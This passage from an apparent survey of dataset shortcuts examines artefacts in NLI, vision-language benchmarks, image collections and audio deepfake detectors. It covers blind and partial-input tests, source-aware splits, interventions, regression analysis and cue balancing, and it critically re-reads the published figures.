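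Srikanth and Rudinger had trained RoBERTa, a language model, on SNLI, and it got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right. It had therefore learned to use the premise, although the data offered an easier way to do fairly well. They describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on the 50 examples whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The model may still have relied on the old cue for those examples, or the edits may have been harder to follow.

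Having language models write the hypotheses does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on these hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one language model's output did much better on other models' output than on SNLI, so text from different models may share some patterns.

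### When a partial-input test fails

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input model does no better than chance, because the cue may depend on both parts of the input. To show this, Feng and colleagues added a code word to every premise and every hypothesis in SNLI. When the premise has code word A, the label is entailment if the hypothesis has B, contradiction if it has F, and neutral if it has D. The other code words work the same way. Neither code word reveals the label alone, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

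Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in the original data. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with only the hypothesis. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%, so the classifier now solved 15% of the examples it had previously failed. In one of these, the hypothesis was that a boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". People in the training data who look at a camera are usually smiling, so the classifier correctly chose contradiction. They count this as an artefact because a person would find the word useless. That seems right for the camera, but some of the gain may be legitimate, since knowing that a premise mentions a toy train helps to judge whether a boy is watching one.

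### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Many current benchmarks consist of questions about an image or video. Developers often run a "blind" test, in which the model receives the question without the image or video. A model can pass this test by using facts learned in earlier training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or by exploiting regularities in the benchmark's own answers.

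Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate these two explanations. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every part has served as the test. Subtracting the model's score before this training shows how much it learned from patterns in the benchmark. Chance and the scoring rules differ between benchmarks, so the gains matter more than the scores:

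| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, the answer to more than half the counting questions is "2". CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and "bookcase" is wrong in all 42 that mention one.

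Training produced no gain on MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge, but OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from knowledge it already had. An ordinary blind test can also miss learnable patterns. Before training, the language model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, which its makers had filtered to require vision. Training then raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by only 5.4.

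Brown and colleagues also showed that a model can learn these patterns without seeing the test answers. They trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so the videos contributed little to the improvement.

The audit of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions took about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Brown and colleagues say a small gain is only a lower bound, since a stronger language model might find more. A test that leaves out the picture also can't detect a cue inside the picture, such as a watermark.

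Results from testing models without visual input vary widely across the benchmarks of 2026. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, gave GPT-6 Astra all 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times. If each attempt at those 67 had been a coin flip, about nine or ten should have passed every time. The model therefore seems to have been guessing, but it had not trained on the answers, so the test cannot show what it might have learned from them. On the Korean benchmark *KMMMU* (2026), removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 45.2% to 20.4%.

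Other benchmarks did much worse. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) examines a task in which the user supplies a picture and describes a change to it, and the system must find an image that fits both. On the CIRR benchmark, the text alone or the picture alone was enough to put the right image in the top ten results for 83.6% of queries. This figure combines the successes of several retrieval systems, so it overstates what any one could do. Still, the system that did best with text alone succeeded on 56.7% of queries, compared with 70.1% when it also had the picture.

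*NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali and English benchmark, tests whether models can tell when a caption misrepresents a picture. Each picture appears with both labels, so the picture alone doesn't reveal the answer, but a text-only model scored 94.65 and a similar model with pictures scored 94.56. The researchers then swapped the test pictures or replaced them with black squares, and at most one of the second model's 228 predictions changed. This is stronger evidence that the model ignored the pictures than the similar scores are, because two models can reach the same score in different ways.

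### Guessing the dataset

Artefacts can also reveal where an example came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections, including Pascal VOC, and trained a simple classifier to identify each image's collection. It was 39% accurate. If all 12 collections had been random samples of the same visual world, it could have done no better than guessing, which gives 8%. With cropped pictures of cars from five collections, accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. One collection, for example, was heavily weighted towards side views, and another had many racing cars.

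These differences also affected recognition. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on six datasets, and their mean AP was 53.4% on images from the same dataset and 27.5% on images from the others. Pascal VOC 2007 had the smallest drop, from 35.2% to 32.6%. It therefore looked fairly sound despite the horse watermark, but Torralba and Efros tested only cars and people, not horses.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing experiment with three much larger and more varied collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network correctly identified the source collection for 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

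As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. Networks could memorise small training sets, but on new images they did no better than chance. The high accuracy on the real collections therefore reflects differences between them.

It is less clear what those differences are. Liu and He added noise, blur or colour changes to all the images, or reduced their resolution, to suppress faint technical traces. Accuracy was still 68.4% when the images were 32 pixels across, and Liu and He concluded that the networks used more than such traces.

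Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these checks overlooked the original size of the images. Networks resize every image to the same dimensions, which leaves traces that depend on the original size. They gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels across, a common size in DataComp. Three networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. In another test, they resized each image, restored it to its original size and kept only the difference between the original and the restored version. Networks trained on these differences reached 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than when trained on the images themselves. This test does not quite isolate the effect of resizing, because the differences are largest at edges and so probably still show the outlines of objects.

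Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by visual content, using a pretrained model and no dataset labels. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, and they conclude that differences in content are small. That conclusion seems too strong, because sorting by similarity may separate dogs from buildings before it separates one collection from another. A simple classifier trained on the same pretrained features reached 66.9%, so the features contained more information about the source than the sorting revealed, though some of it may have come from technical traces.

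If a benchmark's sources supply the labels in different proportions, a model that can identify the source can use it to help predict the label. A useful check for a spoofing benchmark is whether a model can distinguish genuine examples from different sources, since these contain no traces of forgery. In ASVspoof 2021, the share of silence distinguished two sets of genuine speech.

### Shared sources on both sides of a split

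Metadata can show that photographs share a source without any model. In Pascal VOC 2007, each photograph's annotation file has a source field that includes the website and owner. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) explains that the organisers hid this information until the competition was over, presumably so that entrants could not look up the test photographs. The organisers could have counted each owner's photographs by class from the start.

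If one account had supplied all of the roughly 112 tagged horse photographs, it would stand out in a count of horse photographs by account. Horses appear in 561 of the collection's 9,963 photographs, so 112 photographs chosen at random would include about six with horses. The count would give someone a reason to look at that account's photographs side by side, though it would not reveal the tag itself.

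Random splitting almost guarantees that a prolific photographer appears in both training and testing. If each photograph is equally likely to go to either side, the chance that all *n* photographs by one owner land on the same side is 2 × (½)ⁿ. This is about 6% for five photographs and practically zero for 112. The development kit describes an even split with similar proportions of each class on both sides, but no rule for keeping each owner's photographs on one side. The organisers removed near-duplicates, but this would not have helped, because two quite different photographs can carry the same tag.

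A source-aware split puts everything from one source in either the training set or the test set. A classifier therefore either never sees that source's tag in training or cannot use it to raise its test score. A much lower score than on a random split is a warning sign that the classifier relies on the tag when it is available, though some of the drop may be domain shift from unfamiliar photographers, cameras and places.

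The tagged photographs carry several different copyright notices, so splitting the data by owner might still leave some of them on both sides if the website used more than one account.

Source-aware splits also miss cues that all the sources share. Brown and colleagues repeated their audit of VSI-Bench, keeping all the questions about a scene on the same side of the split. The gain from training a language model fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, since the same templates produced the questions for every scene. The score of a simpler model that used hand-picked features of the questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, so sharing scenes across the split had helped it more. Splitting ASVspoof 2019 by speaker would probably not remove the silence cue, which separates genuine from synthetic speech whoever the speaker is.

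### Which test would have found the horse tag?

The times below are rough estimates for someone who already has the photographs, labels and source information.

| Test | Would it have found the tag? | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Count photographs by owner and class | Very probably, if the tagged photographs came from one or a few accounts | Minutes |
| View one class at a time as thumbnails | Probably, since 50 random horse photographs would include about ten with tags | Minutes per class |
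| Compare simple properties | Only if someone measured lettering or sharp edges near the bottom | Hours, mostly spent choosing properties |
| Train on the bottom strip of each photograph | Probably, if someone then inspected the highest-ranked strips | Hours |
| Use a source-aware split | It might have lowered the horse score, but without showing why | One more training run |
| Guess the dataset | Probably not, because only about 1% of the collection carries the tag | Hours, plus several other collections |

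A classifier could beat chance at finding horses from the bottom strip without any tag, because hooves, grass and the feet of hurdles also appear there. Its score would therefore be ambiguous, so someone needs to inspect the strips. Sorting them by score would probably put many of the tagged ones near the top, where a person could see what they had in common.

A repeated notice is much easier to spot when dozens of horse photographs appear together as thumbnails. An inaudible watermark or a compression setting would not show up this way, so a developer would have to look for it with metadata, measurements or a trained model.

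## How can interventions show that a trained model uses a cue?

An intervention means changing only the suspected cue in an example and checking whether the model's output changes. If it does, the model responds to the cue, which tests of the data alone cannot show. The evidence is strongest when the output changes in the direction expected from the cue's correlation with the label, and when a similar model trained without the cue barely changes its output. Testing a model on data from another source is simpler, but a poor result could come from either a shortcut or domain shift.

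### Editing the test data or the training data

Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright tag from a horse photograph and added it to a picture of a car. Editing test pictures like this shows what a trained model responds to. A researcher can also edit the training examples and train a new model, which shows what that kind of model would learn if the cue were in its training data.

The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose a detector of fake speech has learned to treat a long silence as a sign of a genuine recording. Adding silence to a fake should make the detector rate it as more genuine, and adding silence to a genuine recording should cause few errors. If the extra silence only disrupts the detector, the errors could go either way. Editing each class separately helps to distinguish these cases.

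### Detectors that are nearly perfect or worse than chance

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, planted cues in the ASVspoof 2019 logical access data. They used five kinds of edit:

- MP3 compression at a random bit rate between 16 and 256 kilobits per second
- white noise at a random level
- a change of loudness to a random level
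- blanking, which replaces some of the non-speech with exact zeros
- µ-law encoding, a telephone method that stores the waveform less precisely

The researchers edited every recording of one class in the training set and every recording of one class in the test set. The edit helped the detector when they chose the same class in both sets and misled it when they chose opposite classes.

Sahidullah and colleagues extended these experiments, using a version of AASIST trained with RawBoost, which adds noise and distortion to the training recordings. The table shows the EERs of this detector and a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), both trained with the edit on the fakes:

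| Edit | GMM, test fakes edited | GMM, genuine test speech edited | AASIST, test fakes edited | AASIST, genuine test speech edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 0.00% | 97.85% | 0.52% | 36.03% |
| White noise | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.95% |
| Blanking | 0.57% | 90.53% | 0.56% | 27.06% |
| µ-law | 0.38% | 82.02% | 1.62% | 1.64% |
| Loudness | 7.83% | 9.00% | 1.32% | 9.88% |

Without any edits, the GMM's EER was 7.92%. When it had learned from noisy fakes, the same trained detector could look perfect or get almost every ranking backwards, depending on which test recordings had the noise. (The 2023 paper prints identical EERs for AASIST and another network, presumably by mistake, so the AASIST figures here come from the later paper.)

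These results show how readily detectors learn a planted cue. They do not show that the original ASVspoof data contain an MP3 or noise cue, or that an ordinary detector uses one. For that, the detector has to learn from the original recordings. Sahidullah and colleagues ran this test too, with these EERs for the GMM:

| Edit to the test recordings | Fakes only | Genuine speech only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
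| MP3 | 4.01% | 61.26% | 44.83% |
| White noise | 21.06% | 32.28% | 52.55% |
| Blanking | 1.82% | 87.18% | 65.10% |
| µ-law | 4.72% | 12.92% | 8.30% |
| Loudness | 8.28% | 8.32% | 8.70% |

MP3 compression pushed the detector's scores towards "spoofed" for both classes, making fakes easier to detect and genuine speech look fake. When both classes were compressed, the compression was unrelated to the label, yet the detector did little better than guessing. A large rise in error after an edit can therefore come from domain shift alone.

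Blanking both classes made the GMM worse than chance. This may be because genuine recordings contain more silence, so the edit changed them more. The edit hardly affected AASIST, whose EER stayed between 1.56% and 1.82% whichever test recordings were edited. The edited recordings therefore still contained the evidence needed to tell genuine speech from fake.

### A regression on the detector's scores

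A rise in EER does not show whether genuine recordings scored lower, fakes scored higher, or both. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore model the scores themselves, using a linear mixed-effects model:

*s*ᵢ = *μ* + *d* · *y*ᵢ + *β*ᵀ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

- *s*ᵢ is the detector's score for recording *i*, where higher means more genuine.
- *μ* is the average score of a fake when the other terms are zero.
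- *y*ᵢ is 1 for genuine speech and 0 for a fake, so *d* is the gap between the classes.
- *u*ᵢ describes the edit or the suspected cue, and *β* gives its effect on the score.
- *b*ᵢ is a random effect shared by a group of recordings, such as all those from one speaker.
- *ε*ᵢ is the variation left over.

The fixed effects, *d* and *β*, apply to every recording. Recordings from the same speaker tend to be similar, so a thousand recordings from ten speakers contain less independent evidence than a thousand from different speakers. A random effect accounts for this similarity.

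For the planted cues, the model has no group effect and becomes an ordinary regression:

*s*ᵢ = *μ* + *d* · *y*ᵢ + *β*₁ · Δ₁ᵢ + *β*₀ · Δ₀ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

Δ₁ᵢ is 0 if the test recording matches the genuine training recordings (both have the edit or neither does) and 1 if it doesn't. Δ₀ᵢ is defined the same way for the fake training recordings. If the detector uses the edit, a mismatch with the genuine training recordings should lower the score (*β*₁ below zero), and a mismatch with the fake training recordings should raise it (*β*₀ above zero).

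Suppose only the fakes have noise, in both training and testing. Test fakes differ in noise from the genuine training speech, and their average score is *μ* + *β*₁. Genuine test recordings differ in noise from the training fakes and average *μ* + *d* + *β*₀. The average genuine score therefore exceeds the average fake score by *d* + *β*₀ − *β*₁. If the noise is moved from the test fakes to the genuine test recordings, this difference becomes *d* + *β*₁ − *β*₀.

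In the fitted models, *β*₁ and *β*₀ are equal and opposite, so *β*₀ alone gives the strength of each cue. For the GMM, *β*₀ was 0.533 standard deviations of the score for noise, 0.513 for MP3, 0.341 for blanking, 0.173 for µ-law and 0.002 for loudness. With *d* = 0.120 for noise, the gap is 1.19 when the noise helps and −0.95 when it misleads, which means that fakes then score higher than genuine speech on average.

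The regression gets the direction of the effect right but greatly understates its size. If the scores are normally distributed with the same variance *σ*², the EER is Φ(−gap/(2*σ*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted variance is 0.771, which implies EERs of about 25% when the noise helps and 71% when it misleads. The actual EERs were about 0% and 100%. For unedited data, the regression implies an EER of 47%, but the actual figure was 7.92%. The regression uses one set of coefficients for three separately trained detectors (one for the original data and one for each edited class), whose scores may have different spreads. The coefficients are therefore more useful for ranking cues than for predicting errors.

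### The same regression without edits

Researchers can also use the model when they cannot edit a cue. Sahidullah and colleagues measured the share of non-speech in each original recording and calculated how strongly it suggested genuine speech:

*ℓ*ᵢ = ln[*p*(*w*ᵢ | genuine)/*p*(*w*ᵢ | fake)]

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of non-speech, and *ℓ*ᵢ is positive if that share is more typical of genuine speech. They then regressed the scores on *ℓ*ᵢ, with random effects for the speaker and the attack method.

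For genuine recordings, the coefficient was 3.78 for the GMM and 3.89 for AASIST, so recordings with more typical amounts of silence tended to score higher. For fakes, it was −2.67 and −1.49, so fakes with more genuine-looking amounts of silence tended to score lower. A detector that simply treated silence as a sign of genuine speech would give positive coefficients in both classes. Sahidullah and colleagues conclude from the size of the coefficients that silence influences the scores more than noise does. The association with silence does look stronger, but the opposite signs make it hard to attribute to a silence shortcut.

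They also applied the method to speaker verification, using pairs of recordings. The EER was 0.11% when same-speaker pairs came from the same YouTube recording and different-speaker pairs differed in both gender and country. It rose to 2.63% when same-speaker pairs came from different recordings and different-speaker pairs matched on gender and country. In the regression, sharing a recording raised the similarity score by 0.171, almost a third of the 0.534 gap between same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. Matching gender or country added only about 0.01. The system therefore probably recognised speakers partly by the background and microphone.

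### A causal test for a shortcut

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues try to separate shortcuts from domain shift with a causal graph. It starts with the mechanism *M* that produced the speech, either a human voice or a synthesiser. *M* determines the true class *S* and leaves two kinds of trace in the recording:

- *Z*, the traces that synthesis itself leaves, such as errors in how the sound waves line up
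- *C*_d, the artefacts of a particular production process, such as missing silence or a standard peak volume

A third influence, *C*ᵢ, covers telephone lines, compression and other channel effects that do not depend on *M*. The detector turns the recording into an internal representation, *Ẑ*, which it uses to make its decision. Ideally, *Ẑ* would depend only on the traces of synthesis.

A shortcut exists, by their definition, if two conditions hold together:

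1. *C*_d is associated with *S* in the training data.
2. *Ẑ* still carries information about *C*_d once *Z* is known.

Domain shift needs neither condition.

Measuring the data can establish the first condition. Rubio and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence and found that silence separated the classes strongly in ASVspoof 2019 but barely in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, whose makers had trimmed it. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training set made silence more informative, because the makers had not trimmed it there.

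The second condition seems too weak, because a representation can carry information that doesn't affect the detector's decision. Elabid and Arar could predict the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer of WavLM (*R*² of about 0.74, where 1 is perfect), a speech model that nobody had trained to detect fakes. Showing a shortcut also requires evidence that the cue affects the decision, which the interventions test.

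### Adding four seconds of silence

Rubio and colleagues tested five detectors built on XLS-R, a large pretrained speech model. They added four seconds of exact zeros or noise to the start or end of test recordings, removed frequency bands, added background noise and changed the volume. They applied each edit either to fakes only or to both classes.

They measured the damage with a detection cost at a fixed threshold, using the weights from ASVspoof 2019. Elabid and Arar list these weights. They assume that 5% of attempts are fakes and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting genuine speech. With the usual normalisation, this gives

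cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted).

Accepting everything gives a cost of 1, and rejecting everything gives a cost of 1.9. The highest costs Rubio and colleagues report are about 1.87, which fits this formula.

The main measure is the relative rise in cost, (new cost − old cost)/old cost. The table shows the effect of four seconds of zeros at the start of the fakes in ASVspoof 2019. All the detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, and two were also trained on ASVspoof 5. "Varied" refers to a training method that trims silence and makes several other changes to the recordings.

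| Training | Cost before | Relative rise | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, RawBoost, speech model frozen | 0.109 | +1.43 | 0.26 |
| 2019, RawBoost | 0.004 | +63.73 | 0.26 |
| 2019, varied | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, RawBoost | 0.006 | +15.60 | 0.10 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, varied | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

The two detectors have similar costs after padding, even though their relative rises in cost, 63.73 and 0.49, differ by a factor of about 130. The first detector's cost started close to zero, so an absolute increase of about 0.25 produced a very large relative rise. The other's cost rose by about 0.10. Rubio and colleagues warn about near-zero denominators and report the original costs, but they still base their main conclusions on the relative figures.

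Because the threshold is fixed, the results also show which errors changed. Padding only the fakes can change only the share of fakes accepted. Comparing this with the result for padding both classes gives the change for genuine speech. For the detector with varied training on the 2019 data, padding the fakes raised the cost by 0.099, but padding both classes lowered it by 0.022. Padding the genuine recordings must therefore have lowered the cost by about 0.122, which means 6.4 percentage points fewer of them rejected. The same calculation gives these approximate changes for all five:

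| Training | Fakes accepted | Genuine speech rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, RawBoost, speech model frozen | +16 points | −3.5 points |
| 2019, RawBoost | +25 points | −0.1 points |
| 2019, varied | +10 points | −6.4 points |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, RawBoost | +9 points | −0.2 points |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, varied | −6 points | +16 points |

(The original cost of 0.004 is rounded, so the 25 points could be anything from about 22 to 29.)

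There is good evidence that the RawBoost detector trained on the 2019 data treats silence as a sign of genuine speech. Adding silence let about a quarter more of the fakes pass and barely reduced the detector's accuracy on genuine speech.

The other conclusions need changing, because both detectors with varied training still responded to silence, although Rubio and colleagues describe them as "fully decoupled" from the silence artefact. For the detector trained only on the 2019 data, padding made both classes look more genuine, so the response was still in the old direction. For the one trained on both datasets, the direction reversed, and padding made recordings look more fake.

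They also argue that more training data does not solve the problem if the new data contain the same cue. The RawBoost detector trained on both datasets still responded to silence. But padding raised the share of fakes it accepted by only about 9 points, compared with 25 for the detector trained on the 2019 data alone, and its cost after padding was the lowest of the five. The extra data seem to have helped considerably, even without trimming.

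A similar problem affects their comparison with ASVspoof 2021. For the RawBoost detector trained on the 2019 data, adding noise to the start of the fakes raised the cost by 65.95 times its original value on the 2019 test set, but by only 0.67 times on the 2021 set. They attribute this difference to the weaker link between silence and the label in the 2021 data. But the original cost was 0.004 on the 2019 set and 0.302 on the 2021 set, so the absolute rise in 2021 was about 0.20, not far below the 0.26 for 2019.

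### Did the padding push out the speech?

The detectors take inputs of 64,600 samples, or just over four seconds, and four seconds of padding fills 64,000 of them. If the software padded each recording and then kept only the beginning, about 0.04 seconds of the original recording would remain, and the test would compare inputs that were almost entirely silence.

The paper does not explain how the padded recordings were fitted to the input length, but its results make it very unlikely that the detectors received almost nothing but zeros. If they had, genuine and fake recordings would have looked nearly identical, and a detector would have had to accept almost all of them, with a detection cost of about 1, or reject almost all, with a detection cost of about 1.9. With padding on both classes, the RawBoost detector trained on the 2019 data had a detection cost of only 0.26, and the one with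 varied training had 0.18. Both must still have received enough speech to separate most of the recordings.

Some speech may still have been lost. Keeping the middle four seconds of a padded three-second recording would leave only half of the speech. Even without loss, four seconds of silence is far longer than the silences in the training data, so the test mixes the suspected cue with unfamiliar input. Smaller additions would be more informative. A researcher could add between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds of silence to the start of the fakes, bringing their opening silences up to about the typical length in genuine recordings, and see whether their scores rise steadily.

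### Filters and noise

Removing frequencies below 2 kHz from both classes raised the detection cost for the varied detector trained on the 2019 data from 0.203 to about 1.83. Rubio and colleagues think the filter removed real traces of synthesis. If so, more fakes should have passed, but slightly fewer did, and the share of genuine recordings rejected rose by about 90 percentage points. The detector may simply have rejected speech that the filter had made unnatural.

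A fixed threshold cannot show whether the detector lost the ability to separate the classes or merely gave all the recordings lower scores. An EER would help to distinguish these. When Staněk and colleagues edited the sound of the silences, AASIST accepted nearly every fake, but its EER showed that it still ranked most recordings correctly. They also reduced the energy between 1,000 and 1,600 Hz to a tenth of its original level, and no detector's EER rose by more than 0.6 points. That band is much narrower, so the two results need not conflict.

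The noise results are more convincing in absolute terms. Loud noise on both classes raised the detection cost of the RawBoost detector trained on the 2019 data from 0.004 to only 0.02, but raised it from 0.006 to 0.30 for the version also trained on ASVspoof 5. Rubio and colleagues suggest that the extra data taught the detector to use energy differences between the classes. This is plausible because the energy of the recordings separated the classes better in the combined training data.

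They treat compression and telephone transmission as examples of domain shift because each did similar harm to detectors with and without the varied training. This similarity is a useful clue, but it could also mean that both kinds of detector had learned the same shortcut.

### Using a second model as a control

A better way to separate the explanations is to test the same edit on a model that had no chance to learn the cue. In Elabid and Arar's trimming experiment, the classifiers trained without silence serve as this control. For the fourth layer of WavLM, trimming the test recordings raised the EER by 6.27 percentage points for the classifier trained with silence, but by only 0.62 points for the one trained without it.

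If trimming mainly damaged the speech, both classifiers should have suffered. The difference, called an interaction, is

(5.99 − 5.37) − (7.75 − 1.48) = −5.65 points.

The interaction ranged from −5.65 to −15.74 points across all 24 combinations of layer and classifier, and every uncertainty interval excluded zero. This is strong evidence that the classifiers trained on ordinary recordings relied on the silence, whether its length or its sound.

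The effect also differed between attacks as one would expect. When Elabid and Arar trimmed both the training and the test recordings, the EER for A10, a text-to-speech method that produces little silence, rose by between 16.7 and 24.3 points. For the voice conversion method A18, it rose by at most 1.0 point. If trimming had damaged recordings in general, it would probably have affected the two attacks more evenly.

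### Testing on data from elsewhere

Researchers can test a model on data from a different source without first guessing which cue it uses. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this with chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Detectors that seemed accurate on X-rays from their original sources did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers also examined what the detectors used in the images, which gave stronger evidence of shortcuts than the fall in accuracy alone.

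*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), by Müller, Czempin and colleagues, introduced the In-the-Wild speech collection. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had EERs about 200% to 1,000% higher on it, and many did no better than guessing. Training the best detector on all the ASVspoof 2019 recordings, including the evaluation set with its newer attacks, did not improve its EER on In-the-Wild, which was 33.1%. Müller and colleagues note that all parts of ASVspoof 2019 come from the same underlying collection of speech, so the extra recordings may have added little variety.

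Detectors have since improved. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a baseline detector with an EER of 0.34% on ASVspoof 2019 and 8.28% on In-the-Wild. It does far better on In-the-Wild than detectors from 2022, although the increase of more than 2,300% between the two datasets can hide this.

Newer test sets remain difficult. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains deepfakes that people shared online during 2024. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the AUC of audio detectors was about 50% lower on it than on earlier benchmarks. If the AUC was close to 1 before, it would now be about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

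Researchers interpret such results differently. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) suggests that detectors may rely on shortcuts, namely high-frequency traces that noise or compression easily destroys. *Audio Deepfake Detection Using Temporal Coherence Analysis* (2026) attributes its detectors' poor results on In-the-Wild to a substantial domain shift. Both explanations could be right, but the scores are not evidence for one over the other. Even the high-frequency traces might be real marks of synthesis, in which case losing them to compression would be domain shift.

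*Harder or Different?* (2024) divides the performance loss on new recordings into a part due to greater difficulty and a part due to difference. For In-the-Wild, it attributes the whole gap of 31 to 78 percentage points to difference, which suggests that the recordings are not inherently harder to classify. But "difference" covers both misleading cues and unfamiliar microphones, so this division does not identify shortcuts.

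A good result on outside data is not conclusive either, because the new dataset may contain the same cue. For example, two deepfake video collections share a file-size cue.

Elabid and Arar's trimming results help show how much of the gap in error rate between two datasets came from silence. Their fourth-layer classifier's EER was 16.8 points higher on In-the-Wild than on ASVspoof 2019. Trimming silence in both training and testing reduced the gap to 9.1 points, but more than half of that reduction came from a higher EER on ASVspoof 2019. The EER on In-the-Wild fell by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the original gap. Other cues, unfamiliar recording conditions and newer synthesisers could all have contributed to the rest.

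## What removes a shortcut, and at what cost?

Making a known cue equally common in every class is usually the safest remedy because it stops the cue from predicting the label and leaves most other evidence in place. Deleting the cue also works but may remove legitimate evidence. Methods that change the model or its training can weaken a shortcut, but only if someone has found the cue and described it accurately. Any of these remedies can lower the score on the original test, whether or not it works.

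### Deleting the cue

The simplest remedy is to discard every example that contains the cue. For the horse classifier, this would remove about 57 of the 287 training photographs of horses. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out that such examples also contain useful features, so discarding them does the most harm when data are scarce.

Editing out the cue keeps the examples but can create a new artefact. If someone paints over the tag in the 57 photographs, the painted patch appears only on pictures of horses, and a classifier can learn the patch instead. Painting over the same corner of every photograph avoids this but hides some hooves and grass. Similarly, trimming silence from speech recordings can remove legitimate evidence.

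### Balancing the cue

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of horses, and 20 of the horse photographs carry a tag. Someone then adds the tag to 180 of the other 900 photographs:

| Photographs | Horse | No horse | Chance of a horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: tag | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Before: no tag | 80 | 900 | 8.2% |
| After: tag | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| After: no tag | 80 | 720 | 10% |

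After balancing, a photograph has a 10% chance of showing a horse whether or not it has a tag. The tag no longer helps to predict the label, because it appears on 20% of each class:

*P*(tag | horse) = *P*(tag | no horse).

The tag has to appear on the same proportion of horse photographs as of other photographs. If 20 horse photographs and only 20 others had the tag, half of all tagged photographs would show horses, five times the proportion in the whole set. Anders and colleagues suggest giving every class the same number of examples with the artefact, which works only if the classes are about the same size.

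Balancing one cue leaves other cues in place. If the tagged horse photographs also have a white border and the editor copies only the tag to other photographs, the border still appears only on 20 horse photographs, and the classifier can use it instead. The pasted tags may also look sharper than the originals, giving the classifier another cue.

Two cues can together reveal the label even when each is balanced across the classes. Suppose half the horse photographs have both a tag and a border and half have neither, while half the other photographs have only a tag and half have only a border. Each cue then appears on half of each class, but the combination determines every label.

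Müller and Debus balanced an inaudible watermark by adding it to real and fake speech alike. Xiao and Dang (2026), in *VeriSpoof*, tried the same approach with several kinds of audio processing. Their detector is an audio language model, which answers questions about a recording in sentences. They trained one version without the processing, one with the same processing applied to both classes, and one that also had to name the processing in its answers. They then edited test recordings and counted the errors:

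| Edit and test set | Error counted | No processing in training | Both classes processed | Both processed, and named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove sound below 2 kHz, ASVspoof 2019 | Fakes accepted | 26.8% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Remove sound below 2 kHz, ASVspoof 5 | Fakes accepted | 11.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Remove sound below 2 kHz, In-the-Wild | Fakes accepted | 11.9% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Add 0.5 seconds of digital silence, ASVspoof 5 | Genuine speech rejected | 12.4% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
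| Raise volume until it distorts, ASVspoof 5 | Genuine speech rejected | 15.6% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

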